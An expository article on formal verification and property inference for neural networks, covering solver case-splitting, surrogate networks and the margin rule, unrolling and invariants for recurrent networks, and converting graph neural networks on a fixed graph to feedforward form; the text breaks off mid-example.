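# Inferring formal properties of neural networks by converting them to feedforward form

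## Networks, properties and the tools that check them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many numerical parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. Testing shows how the function behaves on the inputs tried. Formal verification aims to prove that the network behaves in a stated way on every input from a stated set, which is usually infinite. More than a dozen tools now attempt such proofs, and a smaller group looks for statements worth proving. Most of these tools are designed for feedforward networks, whose input is a list of numbers of fixed length, so they can't directly analyse networks that take graphs or sequences as input. One solution is to rewrite such a network, or part of it, as a feedforward network and analyse this surrogate instead.

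### What a feedforward network computes

*Inferring Properties of Graph Neural Network* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2024) presents GNN-Infer, the most fully worked example of converting neural networks to feedforward form. The feedforward networks it uses are finite chains of three kinds of layer. An affine layer maps an input vector x to Ax + b, where A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer replaces every negative entry with 0. A max-pooling layer outputs the largest entry in each of several predefined groups. The network's first matrix fixes the input length, because a matrix with m columns can only multiply a vector of length m.

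A network small enough to compute by hand comes from Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes. It has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂), y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

For the input (3, 5), the three neurons receive −2, 5 and −5. ReLU turns these into 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. For (4, −1) they receive 5, −1 and 1, which become 5, 0 and 1, and the output is 5 + 0 − 1 = 4. The network computes the larger of its two inputs. This holds in general, because h₂ − h₃ always equals x₂, and h₁ adds exactly the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, if it does. (So ReLU and affine layers can imitate max pooling, at the price of some extra neurons.)

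Bollig then keeps the shape of the network and changes the weights to numbers like 0.33 and −1.03. The new network maps (3, 2) to 3.049 and (4, 93) to 92.79. It seems to approximate the maximum of its two inputs, but nobody can tell by inspection how large its errors get or which inputs cause them. The same is true of trained networks, which have thousands or millions of weights.

Both networks are piecewise linear. Each ReLU is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it outputs 0. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a single affine function. In the first network, y = x₁ wherever h₁ is on and y = x₂ wherever it is off.

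### Checking a property and finding one

A property is a statement of the form "precondition implies postcondition". In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write it as "for all x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))", where f is the network, P is a condition on its inputs and Q is a condition on its outputs. Both conditions are usually linear inequalities. Their main example comes from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose network must not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. A verification tool receives this precondition as intervals for five sensor readings and the postcondition as a constraint on the network's scores. Robustness is also a property of this form. If x is within a small distance ε of a given input, f(x) must be within δ of the network's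 output for that input.

One property of the maximum network is that y ≤ 1 whenever x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1. A verification tool is given this whole statement and has to prove it or find an input that violates it. In property inference, the tool is given only the postcondition y ≤ 1 and has to find a precondition that guarantees it. The best possible answer is "x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1". "x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0" is also correct but nearly useless, because it covers a single point. A useful precondition must therefore be correct and cover many inputs. Some inference tools, including Prophecy, which GNN-Infer uses, start from how neurons behave on sample data, so the preconditions they infer need checking. A verifier can do this, so verification often follows inference.

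### How a solver decides a query

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced the solver Reluplex, which handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Its successor, Marabou, began as a re-implementation of it. Both search for a counterexample, an input that satisfies both the precondition and the negation of the postcondition. For the maximum network, they look for x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 such that y > 1. Each neuron contributes variables to the query, each affine layer contributes linear equations, and each ReLU contributes a constraint linking its input to its output. Without the ReLUs, the query would be a linear program, which standard algorithms solve quickly.

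The search on this query is short. Since x₂ lies between 0 and 1, the second neuron always passes its input through and the third always outputs 0, so neither requires the solver to consider separate cases. The first neuron receives x₁ − x₂, which can be anything from −1 to 1, so the solver has to split the problem into two cases.

- If the neuron is on, y = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, which is at most 1. The demand y > 1 fails.
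- If it is off, y = x₂, which is also at most 1. The demand fails again.

No case is left, so the answer is "unsatisfiable", meaning that no input violates the property and it is proved. If the postcondition were y ≤ 0.9 instead, the first case would contain the input (1, 0), whose output is 1. The answer would then be "satisfiable", with (1, 0) as a counterexample that anyone can confirm by running the network.

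Three ReLUs allow 2³ = 8 combinations of on and off. In this example, the input bounds rule out six of them, but in general n undecided ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so about 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many for a solver to enumerate. Katz and colleagues report that naive splitting fails in practice on all but very small networks.

Reluplex postpones splitting. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs them by adjusting values, and splits on that ReLU only after five repairs. Each split also tightens the bounds on other neurons. After splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds often made splitting on the rest unnecessary. The table gives some results on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that each score five possible advisories and select the one with the lowest score.

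| Property checked by Katz and colleagues | Networks | Answer | Total seconds | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | unsatisfiable | 394,517 | 1,522,384 |
| The same property | 4 | timeout | – | – |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 35 | satisfiable | 82,419 | 284,515 |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | unsatisfiable | 28,156 | 52,080 |
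| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – | – |

The 41 proofs in the first row took an average of about 2.7 hours and 37,000 splits each, a tiny fraction of 10⁹⁰. The solver timed out on the four networks in the second row, so the property may be true or false for them. In the annual competition for these tools, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). A counterexample does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong with the network. The 35 in the third row were real, but further study found the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory.

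Probably no algorithm can avoid exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in that proof, and showed that the problem is already hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their repair also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs, because fixing the state of every ReLU leaves an ordinary linear program. If the number of ReLUs stays below some constant, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time, however wide the affine layers are. A converted network that repeats the original's ReLUs many times may therefore be perfectly faithful and still take too long to check.

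Marabou still works by case analysis. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepSoI, a new default procedure for each step of the search. It adds up how badly the current values violate the ReLU and other piecewise-linear constraints, then tries to reduce the total to zero. When the answer is "unsatisfiable", Marabou can also produce a certificate for a checker to verify, consisting of a tree of the cases with an algebraic proof that each case has no solution. These certificates address a weakness in Reluplex, which used floating-point numbers for speed. Its designers conceded that rounding errors left its answers without a strict guarantee.

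Rounding is still a problem in 2026 because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while the network runs in finite precision. Ladner and colleagues note that whether a counterexample very close to the boundary is valid can depend on the software that runs it. Marabou came second in the 2023 competition but did not enter in 2026, when the tool α,β-CROWN finished first of thirteen.

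### Graphs and sequences

A graph neural network takes a graph as its input: a set of nodes, a set E of directed edges, and a vector of features for each node and sometimes for each edge. The nodes might be the atoms of a molecule or the members of a social network. Each layer updates all the nodes by message passing. For node i, with features xᵢ, the rule is

xᵢ′ = update( xᵢ, aggregate{ message(xᵢ, xⱼ, eⱼᵢ) : (j, i) ∈ E } )

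For every edge from a node j to a node i, the innermost function in the formula, message, combines the features of both nodes with those of the edge, eⱼᵢ. The aggregate function merges all the messages that arrive at i into one vector, either by a linear combination such as a sum or by taking the maximum. The update function then computes i's new features from its old ones and the merged message. Nguyen and colleagues define message and update as feedforward networks that all nodes share.

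Their running example imitates breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node. Each node i carries one number sᵢ, which is 1 if the search has visited the node and 0 if not. The message is the sender's number, the aggregate is the maximum, and the update passes the result on unchanged. Suppose that every node also has an edge to itself, so that visited nodes stay visited. On a graph with nodes 0 and 1 and an edge from 1 to 0, one layer maps (s₀, s₁) to (max(s₀, s₁), s₁). Adding a node 2 with an edge to node 0 changes the input to (s₀, s₁, s₂) and the output to (max(s₀, s₁, s₂), s₁, s₂). Reversing the edge in the two-node graph leaves the input at two numbers but changes the output to (s₀, max(s₀, s₁)). The same network therefore computes a different function on each of the three graphs. Padding the input to a standard length would not give a single function, since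 the edges alone can change what the network computes.

Recurrent networks read a sequence one element at a time and feed their internal state back into themselves. They raise the same difficulty, with sequence length in place of shape. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a recurrent network as an infinite family of loop-free networks, one for each sequence length. Unrolling the recurrent network, which means copying its repeated computation once per element, produces the loop-free network for a given length.

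A solver's query cannot represent a family of this kind, because it has a fixed list of input variables and a fixed set of equations. A claim about all graphs, or about sentences of any length, would need infinitely many queries. Tools for property inference have the same limitation, because the preconditions they produce are conditions on a fixed list of numbers. The competition's benchmarks reflect this limitation. The 2026 overview gives an input dimension for each benchmark, in one case 1.2 million, and includes no graph neural networks. However, the developers of one entrant, NNV, say that it can analyse them, and the developers of several other entrants claim support for recurrent networks.

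The arithmetic inside a graph network is a smaller obstacle than translating the network into a form the verifier can use. Wu and colleagues describe how analysts used Marabou to check Decima, a graph network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. Graph networks were hard to express in ONNX, the standard file format for networks, so the analysts wrote Decima out by hand as a set of constraints. They then checked whether users could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved that users could not do this for the vast majority of the job profiles examined, and found violations in some.

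### The proposal to convert and reuse

In *Toward the Analysis of Graph Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2022) proposed converting graph neural networks to feedforward form as a general method for both verification and property inference. Once the structure of the input graph is fixed, message passing becomes a definite sequence of steps that one can unroll into a feedforward network. Marabou can then check properties of that network, and Prophecy can infer them. Converting separately for every possible graph would be infeasible, and a large graph would produce an unmanageably large network, so they suggested converting only for small subgraphs that recur in the data and strongly influence the predictions.

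They chose conversion to save effort. They acknowledged that analyses designed for graph networks might run more efficiently, but these are slow and difficult to develop, while tools for feedforward networks already exist and have been developed over years. They compared the plan to a common practice in software engineering, where researchers encode a new problem as a logical formula and use a general-purpose solver on it.

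One benchmark in the competition used a similar replacement. The original was a database index made of several networks in a tree, with a switch that chooses which network to run next. Tools could not easily handle the switch, so the benchmark's designers trained one larger network to do the same task as the tree. The 2022 proposal is stricter, requiring a surrogate that computes the same function as the original on the chosen structure.

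When Nguyen and colleagues published the idea, they had worked it through only by hand, on a few small examples. They thought complex graph networks might convert into feedforward networks with nonlinear arithmetic that standard verifiers handle badly. They also said the approach might not scale, in which case algorithms built directly for graph networks could be better in the long run.

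## When a result about the surrogate holds for the original

A proof about the network that replaced the database index may not hold for the original tree of networks. Let f be the original network, g the surrogate, and "P implies Q" the property. A solver working on g returns either a proof or a counterexample. Depending on how f and g are related, either both kinds of result also hold for f or only one does.

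### Four relations

| Relation between f and g | Does a proof about g hold for f? | Does a counterexample for g hold for f? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on every input of a fixed shape | Yes, for that shape | Yes |
| Equal on a declared finite set | Yes, for inputs in the set | Only if it is in the set |
| Every output within a known error ε | If it leaves enough margin | If the violation is large enough |
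| g over-approximates f | Yes | Not necessarily |

The shape in the first row might be a vector of ten numbers, a sequence of 20 vectors or a graph with given edges. If f(x) = g(x) for every x of that shape, an input violates the property on f exactly when it violates it on g, so the solver's answer is right for both. The result covers only that shape, so a proof for sequences of length 20 doesn't show that the property holds for length 21.

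Under the second relation, f and g need to agree only on a list of the inputs that matter. For example, a network that reads two words from a vocabulary of 100 has 10,000 possible inputs. Solvers usually search a continuous region that contains the listed inputs and infinitely many points between them. A proof for the whole region covers every listed input, so it carries over to f on those inputs. A counterexample between the listed points is irrelevant, because it is not a possible input and f may behave differently there. Anyone who establishes the agreement by running f on all 10,000 inputs could check the property at the same time. The surrogate is more useful when a mathematical argument establishes the agreement without enumeration, or when the aim is to find new properties.

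An over-approximation g allows a set of outputs for each input, including the one f produces. If no allowed output violates Q, f's output doesn't either, so a proof about g also holds for f. But a counterexample may use an output that g allows and f never produces. Verification researchers call such a counterexample spurious. A surrogate g within ε of f also yields an over-approximation, which allows every output within ε of g(x).

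A counterexample is easy to check if the solver returns a complete input, because anyone can run f on it and see whether the violation is real. No comparable test exists for a proof about g, so whether it holds for f depends entirely on the relation between the two networks. That relation must cover everything the property mentions. If the precondition concerns inner neurons, as in much of Prophecy's output, f and g must have corresponding neurons as well as equal outputs.

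### The margin rule

Suppose that each output of g differs from the matching output of f by at most ε, for every input that satisfies P. (Here ε is an error in the outputs, not the distance between inputs that appears in robustness properties.) Suppose also that a solver proves that g scores class c above class j by more than 2ε on all these inputs. In the worst case, f scores c lower than g does by ε, and scores j higher by ε. Therefore

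f_c(x) − f_j(x) ≥ (g_c(x) − ε) − (g_j(x) + ε) = g_c(x) − g_j(x) − 2ε > 0

and f ranks c above j too.

Suppose each surrogate score is within ε = 0.1 of the original's. If the surrogate's scores are 0.80 and 0.55, the original ranks the two outputs the same way, because its first score is at least 0.70 and its second is at most 0.65. If the surrogate's scores are 0.70 and 0.55, the original's could be 0.60 and 0.65, which would reverse the ranking.

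To apply the rule, an analyst gives the solver the stricter postcondition g_c > g_j + 2ε. The solver may fail to prove this even though f has the desired property, so a surrogate with a large ε is of little use. Conversely, any input where g_j > g_c + 2ε is also a counterexample for f, because f_j > f_c there. For other linear postconditions, the margin is ε when a single output must stay below a limit, and ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values when the postcondition concerns a weighted sum of outputs. The 2ε margin can be larger than necessary because the errors in the two scores may partly cancel. Bounding the error of the difference f_c − f_j directly avoids this.

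The rule requires an ε that holds for every input satisfying P. One way to get it is from a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving a network's input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L·d. If f and g have Lipschitz constants L_f and L_g, agree on a grid of points, and every input in the region is within r of a grid point, then f differs from its value at the nearest grid point by at most L_f·r, and g by at most L_g·r. Their outputs therefore differ by at most (L_f + L_g)·r anywhere in the region.

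Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute a guaranteed upper bound on L for a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps. The bound covers changes in the network's initial memory as well as in its inputs. So if a surrogate always starts with its memory at zero, while a controller restarts the original with memory values up to a distance r from zero, their outputs differ by at most L·r, which can serve as ε. For networks that predict levels in a simulated system of tanks, the bound was about 1% above the largest sensitivity found by sampling and active search on short sequences, and about 30% above it on longer ones. Sampling can only err by giving too low a sensitivity, and Hamelbeck and Schiffer warn against relying on it alone.

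### Samples and rounding

Two networks can agree on every sampled input and still differ in a formal property, so such agreement is not a fifth relation. Suppose that g outputs 0 for every x between 0 and 1, while f(x) = 1000 · ReLU(x − 0.999). The two functions agree except on the last thousandth of the interval. A thousand random inputs all miss that part with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the networks then look identical. Yet the property "the output is at most 0.5" holds for g and fails for f, which outputs 1 at x = 1. A thousand agreements on independent draws do support the statistical claim, with 95% confidence, that f and g disagree on less than about 0.3% of inputs drawn in the same way. This claim does not cover inputs that an adversary chooses or that come from another source.

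A network can also give different results on a computer than on paper, because computers round numbers. Bollig's networks have rational weights and compute functions on real numbers, and statements that a surrogate "equals" the original usually refer to functions of this kind. Computers often run networks in a 32-bit floating-point format, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. The number 16,777,217 (2²⁴ + 1) needs 25, so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216.

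This is enough to produce a wrong answer from the small network that computes the maximum of two inputs as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). For the input (1, −16,777,216), the first neuron should receive 16,777,217, but after rounding it receives 16,777,216. The second neuron outputs 0 and the third outputs 16,777,216, so the network returns 0, although the maximum is 1. A solver could prove that in exact arithmetic the output is at least x₁ for all inputs, but the running program violates this property.

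Such inputs are extreme. At ordinary magnitudes, rounding errors are tiny and matter only when two scores are nearly equal. But conversion can introduce errors too. Merging two consecutive affine maps into one matrix, or adding the same numbers in a different order, leaves the function on real numbers unchanged but can change the rounded result. A surrogate that equals the original in exact arithmetic may therefore only approximate it when both are run on a computer. The margin rule can cover this case too, if someone has proved a bound on the rounding error to use as ε.

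### Unrolling a recurrent network

Recurrent networks are a good test of these relations because researchers have converted them both exactly and by over-approximation. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) illustrates both methods on a network with one input, one neuron and one memory unit, which stores the neuron's value until the next step. At step t, the network outputs the neuron's value, hₜ = ReLU(xₜ + hₜ₋₁), with h₀ = 0. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0.

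Unrolling this network for five steps gives

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + h₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ + h₂)
- h₄ = ReLU(x₄ + h₃)
- h₅ = ReLU(x₅ + h₄)

Each line is a copy of the same layer. The memory unit is gone, because each copy receives the previous copy's output directly, and one input read at five different times has become five separate inputs. In a larger network, every copy computes ReLU(Wxₜ + Hhₜ₋₁ + b) with the same matrices W and H and the same vector b. (In a strict chain of layers, x₅ has to pass through four ReLU layers before its turn, and they would erase it if it were negative. The surrogate can carry it as the pair ReLU(x₅) and ReLU(−x₅), whose difference is x₅. Solvers that accept arbitrary linear equations don't need this trick.)

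The unrolled network gives the same outputs as the original on every sequence of five inputs, so any proof or counterexample found for it also holds for the original. In Jacoby and colleagues' example, the property is that the output stays below 16 for five steps if every input lies between −3 and 3. Each step adds at most 3 to the output, so it never exceeds 15 and the property holds. A solver can prove this on the five copied layers.

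Unrolling makes the network larger. For a property that involves t steps, unrolling a network with n memory units adds (t − 1)·n nodes, according to Jacoby and colleagues. With 20 steps and 16 memory units, it adds 19 × 16 = 304 nodes. If each is a ReLU, that is about as many ReLUs as in an entire ACAS Xu network, which has 300. Sequences in real applications can be hundreds of steps long. The formula assumes that every hidden neuron has a memory unit. Layers without memory may also need copying if the property involves the output at every step.

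van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, a review of recurrence in vision, describe the same trade-off from the side of neuroscience. The equivalent feedforward network may be too deep to fit in a brain or a device, because it needs a new copy of the connections for each step, while the recurrent network reuses them.

Akintunde, Kevorchian, Lomuscio and Pirovano introduced unrolling as a verification method in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019). Their tool, RNSVerify, checks a single recurrent agent acting in an environment over a bounded number of steps. The bound is essential because, as Bollig proves, no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network of a simple type, whether some input string of any length makes its output reach ½. Bollig's proof shows that these networks can imitate probabilistic automata, for which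 the same question was already known to be undecidable. Unrolling answers the question for each length separately.

### Replacing the memory by an invariant

Jacoby and colleagues avoid the copies by replacing the memory's exact contents with a bound that depends on the time step. For the example network, their method has four stages.

1. Cut the loop. The memory unit becomes an ordinary input m, and the neuron computes ReLU(x + m). A second new input, t, represents the number of the current step. The result is a feedforward "snapshot network" that describes a single step, with only one node more than the original.
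2. Bound the memory. If m could be anything, the solver could choose m = 1,000 and exceed any limit on the output. Jacoby and colleagues therefore add the condition m ≤ 3(t − 1), which means that the memory grows by at most 3 per step.
3. Prove the bound by induction. At t = 1 the memory is 0, and so is the bound. Now assume that the bound holds at step t. The memory at step t + 1 is the neuron's value at step t, so the solver looks for x between −3 and 3 and m ≤ 3(t − 1) such that ReLU(x + m) > 3t. No such values exist, because x + m is at most 3 + 3(t − 1) = 3t. The bound is thus an invariant, a condition that holds at the first step and, if it holds at one step, also at the next.
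4. Prove the property. With x between −3 and 3, t between 1 and 5 and m ≤ 3(t − 1), the solver looks for an output of at least 16. The largest possible output is 3 + 12 = 15, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds for the original network.

Both solver queries involve a single ReLU, and they still would with 500 steps. The snapshot network is an over-approximation because m can take any value within the bound, even one the real memory never holds. Every real run satisfies the bound, so the search covers every real violation.

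To find a slope such as 3, Jacoby and colleagues fix the form of the invariant in advance, as a pair of straight lines that bound the memory from below and above, and search for the slopes. For the upper line, m ≤ 2(t − 1) is too low and fails the induction test, since an input of 3 at the first step puts 3 into the memory, and the bound at the second step is 2. A slope of 4 passes the test but leaves the property unproved. At step 5 it allows m = 13, and an input of 3 then gives an output of 16. This counterexample is spurious, because the real memory can't exceed 12 at that point. A binary search between these two kinds of failure has to find a slope of at least 3 and below 3.25.

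When several memory units feed into one another, each bound depends on the others, and loosening one can invalidate the proof of another. Jacoby and colleagues therefore choose all the slopes together by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program has constraints for every time step but covers only one layer at a time, and solving it was never the slowest part of their experiments. If the resulting invariant is too weak, they require tighter slopes and try again. The verifier checks every candidate invariant, so a wrong one wastes time but can't lead to a false proof unless the verifier makes a numerical error.

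### What the invariants proved

Jacoby and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called RnnVerify, which uses Marabou as its solver, and tested it on networks that identify a speaker from a voice recording. They compared it with RNSVerify on only one small network, which they trained with a single hidden layer because RNSVerify could not handle their larger ones. Both tools proved every property on this network, but RNSVerify's running time grew much faster with the number of steps. On a query with 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

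The main benchmark has six networks of about 220 neurons each. Each network has 40 inputs, one or two recurrent layers with 2, 4 or 8 memory units each, five ordinary layers of 32 neurons, and 20 outputs, one for each speaker. The test inputs are 25 random vectors, each repeated unchanged at every step of sequences 2 to 20 steps long. The property to check is that the speaker with the second-highest score can't score higher than the top speaker at the last step if no input value changes by more than 0.01. With six networks, 25 vectors and 19 sequence lengths, there are 2,850 queries.

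RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them, or 67%, with a median time of 5.39 seconds and a maximum of 5,701. The other 931 are inconclusive, meaning the network may be vulnerable or the invariants may be too weak. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs it handled at selected lengths, and the total over all 19 lengths.

| Memory units per recurrent layer | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | All lengths (of 475) |
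|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

RnnVerify proved 67% of cases overall, but far fewer when layers were larger and sequences longer. It proved everything for the two networks with only two memory units in each recurrent layer. For the network with eight units in one layer, still very few by practical standards, it proved all 25 cases at two steps, five at three steps and two at each greater length. Unrolling takes much more computation as sequences get longer, while the invariant method remains fast but often proves nothing once a layer has more than a few memory units.

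Jacoby and colleagues blame the straight-line bounds, which widen with every step although the neurons' values usually don't grow much. The bounds can also be too wide when the values do grow. Suppose a second neuron of the same kind adds up the outputs of the first. With inputs of at most 3, the first neuron's output at step t is at most 3t, so the second neuron's values are at most 3, 9, 18 and 30 in the first four steps. A straight line with slope α passes the induction test up to step 5 only if α(t − 1) + 3t ≤ αt at each step, which requires α to be at least 15. With α = 15, the bound on the memory carried from step 4 into step 5 is 60, twice the true maximum of 30.

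The 1,919 proofs establish robustness only in a narrow sense. Each query compares the leading speaker only with the runner-up, so it does not rule out that a third speaker overtakes both. The inputs were random vectors held constant over time, not recordings of speech. In a few cases, RnnVerify proved more at a greater length than at a smaller one, against the general trend, and the team traced this to numerical instability in one of the solvers. They studied only simple recurrent networks and left gated recurrent units and similar designs to future work.

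### Exact constraints and tighter bounds

Later work has tried to limit the size while losing less precision. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, return to exact reasoning without building the unrolled network. They write the behaviour at each step directly as constraints for a mixed-integer solver, and the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps. Before running the solver, they compute rough intervals for all the neurons. These often show that a ReLU is always on or always off, so the solver doesn't have to split on it. In their experiments, this was faster than the previous exact method on every instance, by up to a factor of ten.

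Their example shows why the intervals aren't enough on their own. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁)

starting from z₀ = 0. Taken separately, y₁ lies between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2. The difference y₁ − y₂ could then be as large as 1, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at each step. The intervals prove that z ≤ 2 at step 2 but not at step 3. In fact y₁ never exceeds y₂, because x₁ can't be negative, and z is 0 forever. Exact constraints retain this connection between the two neurons. So would an invariant of the kind that Jacoby and colleagues use, with slope 0, because their method approximates only the memory and leaves the solver to treat the ReLUs exactly. How much an over-approximation loses depends on which part of the network it simplifies.

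Hosseini and colleagues also describe a case in which an over-approximation gives a wrong answer instead of an inconclusive one. To show that an agent can fail to reach its goal, they search for a run that returns to an earlier state and can therefore repeat forever. This search has to use exact constraints, because an over-approximation might contain such a loop even if the real system has none. For claims about all future steps, they also search for invariants. Their procedure may return "unknown", and they prove that no procedure can settle every such claim.

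Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, start from an over-approximation that is quick to compute and refine it where it is least accurate. They enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. For a neuron whose input lies between −0.04 and 0.09, the lines are about 0.028 apart, so an input of 0 could give any output from 0 to 0.028 under the approximation, although the true output is 0. In a recurrent network, this error feeds into the next step and accumulates. Lin and Hong certify an input if the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other score. This is the same margin rule, with computed intervals instead of a fixed ε.

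If certification fails, the method selects a few influential neurons whose input can be positive or negative, and splits each into two cases, one for each sign, in which the ReLU is exact. It favors early time steps, because an error there affects everything that follows. Suppose the correct class's lower bound is 0.18 and the best rival's upper bound is 0.21, so certification fails. After one neuron at the first step is split, these bounds become 0.23 and 0.19 in one case, and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other. The input is now certified, because the correct class's lower bound exceeds the rival's upper bound in both cases.

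The real gains shrink as sequences get longer, as they did for invariants. Lin and Hong increased the size of the allowed disturbance until the bounds that are fast to compute failed, then tried splitting at that size. On networks with 64 hidden ReLU neurons that read small images as sequences, splitting certified 32 of 50 failed cases at 8 steps, but only 12 of 50 at 32 steps. A case that remains uncertified shows only that the bounds and the permitted number of splits were insufficient, not that a counterexample exists.

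*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents RNN-ProVe, a method that gives up proof in order to exclude memory values that no real run produces. It applies to networks that choose actions based on what they have observed so far. The method runs the network to collect memory states, trains a classifier to recognise which states are feasible, and estimates how often bad behaviour occurs among them. The estimate has a stated confidence, and it depends on how well the collected runs cover the possible histories and on how accurate the classifier is. A proof based on an invariant covers every possible state, although the invariant may also include many impossible ones.

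## Converting a graph neural network on a fixed graph

Unrolling a recurrent network gives a chain in which each copy of the layer feeds the next. A graph network can be unrolled the same way, except that the edges determine which copies feed which. Nguyen and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem and an algorithm for GNN-Infer. For every network in the class they define, and every fixed set of nodes and edges, the algorithm constructs a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for all feature values. Proofs and counterexamples found on the feedforward network therefore hold for the original on that graph.

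### What the theorem claims

The class includes networks with any finite number of the message-passing layers described earlier, provided the message and update functions are feedforward and the aggregation is linear or a maximum. Graph attention networks are not in the class, because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input.

Nguyen and colleagues call the conversion "sound" because the surrogate equals the original network on the chosen structure, and "complete" because it works for every network in the class and every structure. In verification, these words usually describe an algorithm's answers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, call a verification algorithm sound if every property it confirms holds, and complete if it confirms every property that holds. The conversion theorem concerns the two networks,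 not a solver's answers.

### The conversion step by step

Suppose the graph has n nodes and m directed edges. The surrogate's input is one vector containing the features of every node and every edge, in a fixed order. Each message-passing layer becomes four operations.

1. Gather. For each edge from j to i, copy xⱼ, xᵢ and eⱼᵢ into a block of their own. A matrix with a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere does this, so the step is affine.
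2. Compute the messages. Place m copies of the message network side by side, one per edge, all with the same weights.
3. Aggregate. Merge the messages that arrive at each node, as in the table below.
4. Update. Place n copies of the update network side by side. Each reads one node's old features and its merged message.

| Aggregation | Operation at a node with k incoming edges | Type of layer |
|---|---|---|
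| Sum | Add the k messages, each with weight 1 | Affine |
| Mean | Add the k messages, each with weight 1/k | Affine |
| Maximum | Take the largest value of each message entry | Max pooling |

The edges have to stay fixed because, if k could vary with the input, computing the mean would require dividing by an input-dependent number, which no affine layer can do. With fixed edges, 1/k is a constant weight. For the maximum, fixed edges mean that the pooling groups are known in advance.

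The four steps produce another vector of node features, so the next message-passing layer can be converted in the same way and appended to the end. Nguyen and colleagues use this to prove the theorem by induction on the number of layers. A one-layer network has a feedforward equivalent, and if the first k layers have one, appending the converted layer k + 1 gives an equivalent for the first k + 1 layers. Their algorithm follows the same argument, looping over layers and nodes.

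Edge features are inputs too. One of the test networks imitates the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths. Node i stores its best known distance dᵢ from the start, and the edge from j to i has length wⱼᵢ. If node 0 has a self-loop of length 0 and one other incoming edge, from node 1, its new distance is min(d₀, d₁ + w₁₀). The minimum isn't in the table, but min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b), so it can be computed by negating the values before and after a max-pooling layer. Since w₁₀ is an input and not a weight of the surrogate, a property can cover all edge lengths within some range.

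Implementations should follow the formal definition rather than the published pseudocode, which passes only the merged message to the update network and omits the node's own features. The omission doesn't affect breadth-first search, because its update function ignores those features. But the reference network for depth-first search uses them in its update formula, so following the pseudocode literally would produce a surrogate for a different network.

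### Breadth-first search on two nodes

In the breadth-first-search example, each message is the sender's number and the aggregation is the maximum. Take the structure with an edge from node 1 to node 0 and a self-loop at each node. Its three edges, in order, are 0→0, 1→0 and 1→1. The message function ignores the receiver, so the gathering step only has to select the senders:

```
⎡ 1  0 ⎤            ⎡ s₀ ⎤
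⎢ 0  1 ⎥  ⎡ s₀ ⎤  = ⎢ s₁ ⎥
⎣ 0  1 ⎦  ⎣ s₁ ⎦    ⎣ s₁ ⎦
```

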